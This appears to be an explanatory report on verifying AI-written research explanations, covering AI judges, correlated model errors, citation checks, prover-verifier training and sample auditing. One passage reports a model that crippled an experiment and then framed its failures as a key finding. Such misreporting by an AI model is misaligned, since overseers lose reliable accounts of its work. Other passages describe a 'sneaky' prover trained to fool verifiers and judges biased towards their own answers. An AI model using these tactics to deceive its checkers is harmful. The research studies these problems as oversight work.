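Newer models seem to face a trade-off between being right and being thorough. On a test of 78 papers, with an AI judge in place of the scientists, 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms met all three standards, but it raised only 27% of the good criticisms that humans had made. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues let it make 15 criticisms instead of five, it raised 42% of the good human criticisms and was just as accurate. All these papers ended up in leading journals, so the results don't show whether AI would catch a paper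 that shouldn't be published.

### Teams with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person and a model check research better together than either does alone. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results by running the code, look for errors in it, and propose further tests of the paper's conclusions.

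Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. Members of the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper or look at the data or code. They could only pass these to ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
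| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Human-only and AI-assisted teams did about equally well on most measures, but the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (errors that could affect the paper's conclusions). The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Finding errors is the part of the exercise most like checking an explanation.

There is only weak evidence that the AI-assisted teams missed errors because they relied too much on ChatGPT. Those that used it less tended to find fewer errors than those that used it more, although the groups were too small to be sure. The AI-assisted teams' main problem was overlooking real errors, and they did not report significantly more false ones than the teams without AI.

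The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now more than two years old. A current model can run code and correct its own mistakes without a person transferring files back and forth, so the 37% is weak evidence of what AI can do today. Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound. The result for AI-assisted teams may be less outdated, because it also depends on how people divide their attention when they have help.

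### Models that judge their own work

A developer may be tempted to use the same model to write an explanation and to check it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested how fair such a judge would be. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. Ansari and colleagues measured each model's bias towards its own answer as

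bias = average rank from the seven other models − rank from the model itself.

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is two places. Subtracting the ranks accounts for some models writing better answers than others.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias was about the same whether or not the models could see the names, so hiding them gives little protection. The models may favour their own style or their own idea of a good answer. They also favoured length, ranking an answer about 1.3 places higher if it was twice as long. Physicians had not finished their own review of the answers, so it is unclear which judges were right when they disagreed.

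Other tests suggest that the bias depends on the model and the task. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some apparent favouritism comes only from a weak judge's uncertainty about hard questions. When the researchers allowed for this, the bias almost vanished on a set of maths problems but remained for seven of 11 models on a general-knowledge test.

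Models can also fail to notice faults in their own research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. It limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone checking only the write-up might have had no reason to doubt that finding.

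### Errors that models share

Using a different company's model as the checker avoids the most direct form of this bias. But two models that learned from much of the same text may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often.

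Suppose two models each get 10% of such questions wrong. If their errors were independent, out of 1,000 questions both would be right on 810 and both wrong on 10. They would choose the same wrong answer on about 3 of those 10. So when they agreed, they would be wrong about 3 times out of 813, or 0.4% of the time.

Now suppose that whenever one model is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in the study. Both are right on 850 questions and both wrong on 50, with the same wrong answer on 30. When they agree, they are wrong 30 times out of 880, or 3.4% of the time. Answers they agree on are still more reliable than one model's answer alone, but they are wrong about eight times as often as they would be if the models' errors were independent.

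Adding more models may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14%. A lawyer who saw all the answers might have recognised the right one, but a client probably would not have.

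Models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of future events by three models and finds a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. But some pairs of models are much more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives results for four pairs on a hard science test. The models in one pair gave the same wrong answer in 47% of the cases where at least one of them was wrong, compared with 2% for another pair. A developer will probably get more from a checker chosen by measuring this overlap than from another well-known model picked without measuring it.

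Shared errors also distort the scores that AI judges give. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. It underestimates models stronger than itself because it marks some of their correct answers as wrong. An old checker may therefore raise more false alarms as the models it checks improve.

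### Whether the source supports the claim

A checker needs less background knowledge if it only has to compare a claim with a source. A citation-checking program splits an explanation into claims, picks out those that need a source, and opens the page cited for each. A model then judges whether the page supports the claim. A link can work and lead to a page on the right subject that still doesn't support the claim.

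*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examines research reports by 14 models. The links in the reports mostly worked and led to relevant pages, but the claims often didn't match what those pages said. Mismatches became more common when the models searched more, so a long list of sources is not a sign of accuracy.

Estimates of how often a cited source supports the claim vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a test by Du and colleagues (2025) with 100 demanding research tasks. The cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with web search. In a 2026 test based on questions people had asked the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests used different tasks and scoring, so the lower figure doesn't mean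 that citations have got worse.

A report that passes the check may fail it after a revision. According to *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), reports by OpenAI's research system lost an average of seven supported claims when researchers asked the system to revise them. A user who asks for a shorter or clearer version would need to have the citations checked again.

An unsupported claim may still be true if the model has cited the wrong page. The more serious limitation is that the program checks only what the explanation includes. If a summary correctly reports that a drug cut hospital admissions by 18%, it passes, even if it omits that nobody in the trial was over 75. To catch such an omission, the checker has to start from the paper, list what a reader needs to know, and look for each item in the summary.

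### Explanations written to be checked

Developers can also train a model to write so that its mistakes are easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A much larger model, the prover, then wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The researchers then trained a new verifier on the sneaky solutions along with the others, and repeated the process for several rounds.

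Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution, however persuasive. In practice, it became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, although the training had used only the small model as a judge. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to spot, but that result came from a pilot study the researchers call potentially flawed.

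When the team trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. But Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that this model also solved more problems, 80% compared with 60% for the model trained to be checkable.

Kim and Lee avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution, without changing the answer, so that a small verifier can check it. In their experiment, the pair got 56.9% of problems right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while a single model trained in roughly the older way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small models from 2023 and 2024 and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

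A model that rewrites a correct but unreadable proof does much the same job as an explainer of research. But both experiments used problems with known answers, so the researchers could reward the verifier for being right. Training on human approval lacks that safeguard, as Wen and colleagues' results showed. To train an explainer of drug trials with such a verifier, a developer would first need many summaries that specialists had marked faithful or unfaithful.

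*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person questioning a model to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a weak checker can test a powerful prover's claim by questioning the prover. The method's mathematical guarantees assume a reliable checker, but a person can misjudge even a check spelled out for them. An honest model may also fail to answer a fair question properly.

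### Checking a random sample

People can measure a model's error rate without reading everything it writes. They draw explanations at random, compare each with its source and count the mistakes. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no mistakes in *n* explanations is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5% when *n* × *e* is about 3, so *n* checks without a mistake show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred clean checks show only that it is below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean checks, or about 4,700 checks in total if one of them finds a mistake.

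The calculation assumes that the checkers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only half, they need 6,000 checks that find no errors to support the same claim. Even specialists can be wrong. When two scientists in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues rated the same criticism, they disagreed about whether it was correct 14% of the time.

The error rate in one specialty can also be higher than the average. If the 3,000 explanations are spread evenly over 30 medical specialties, each has only 100, so the error rate in any one of them could still be almost 3%. And the result applies only to the version of the model that produced the sample.

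AI can reduce the work of checking by screening explanations first, so that people spend most of their time on those it flags. People should still check a random sample of the rest, because an AI checker won't flag errors that it and the explainer both make. Even automatic checks can be impractical to run on everything. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation mistakes to the part of a research system that made them. The researchers sampled up to ten sentences from each part per report because they considered checking every sentence intractable.

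### Who would pay and who would answer for errors

Journals' spending on checks gives some idea of what checking explanations would cost. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of $365 to reproduce a study from one of ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editors. Comparing a short explanation with its paper should take less work. If each comparison takes a specialist half an hour, 3,000 would take 1,500 hours, which is most of a working year, and cost $225,000 at an assumed $150 an hour.

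This is very little for a large company. Clinicians asked OpenEvidence 270 million questions in two and a half years, so the cost of such a sample, spread over all of them, would have been less than a tenth of a cent per question. A specialist review of every answer, at half an hour each, would have taken 135 million hours. Checking everything makes more sense for a text that many people will use, such as the Cochrane summaries whose numerical errors the HIET-1 team corrected, or when each check is quick, as it was for the tutors who approved LearnLM's messages. A journal could pay for one checked explanation of each paper and publish it alongside the abstract.

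The company that runs a model can best afford the sampling and has the full record of answers, but it also benefits from a low error count. It could pay for the work, and an outside body could draw the sample and choose the specialists. Hospitals could require this before buying a system, since one hospital buys for many doctors who could never arrange such a test themselves.

A low error rate doesn't help a patient whose doctor received a wrong answer. The doctor chooses the treatment and is responsible for it, and American guidance on decision software relies on the doctor being able to review the reasoning. Holding the doctor responsible is reasonable when a cardiologist overlooks an obvious error about heart failure, but much less so when a family doctor relies on a summary that left out the trial's age limit, because nothing in the summary would reveal the omission.

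Even with an AI checker, someone still needs to take responsibility. If the checker approves a wrong dose, the company or hospital that chose it should have to explain why it trusted the checker for that task. The company is also the one that can correct the system, and it may be the only one that knows who else received the same wrong answer. It could send a correction to every doctor who received the error, much as a journal prints corrections where all its readers can see them.
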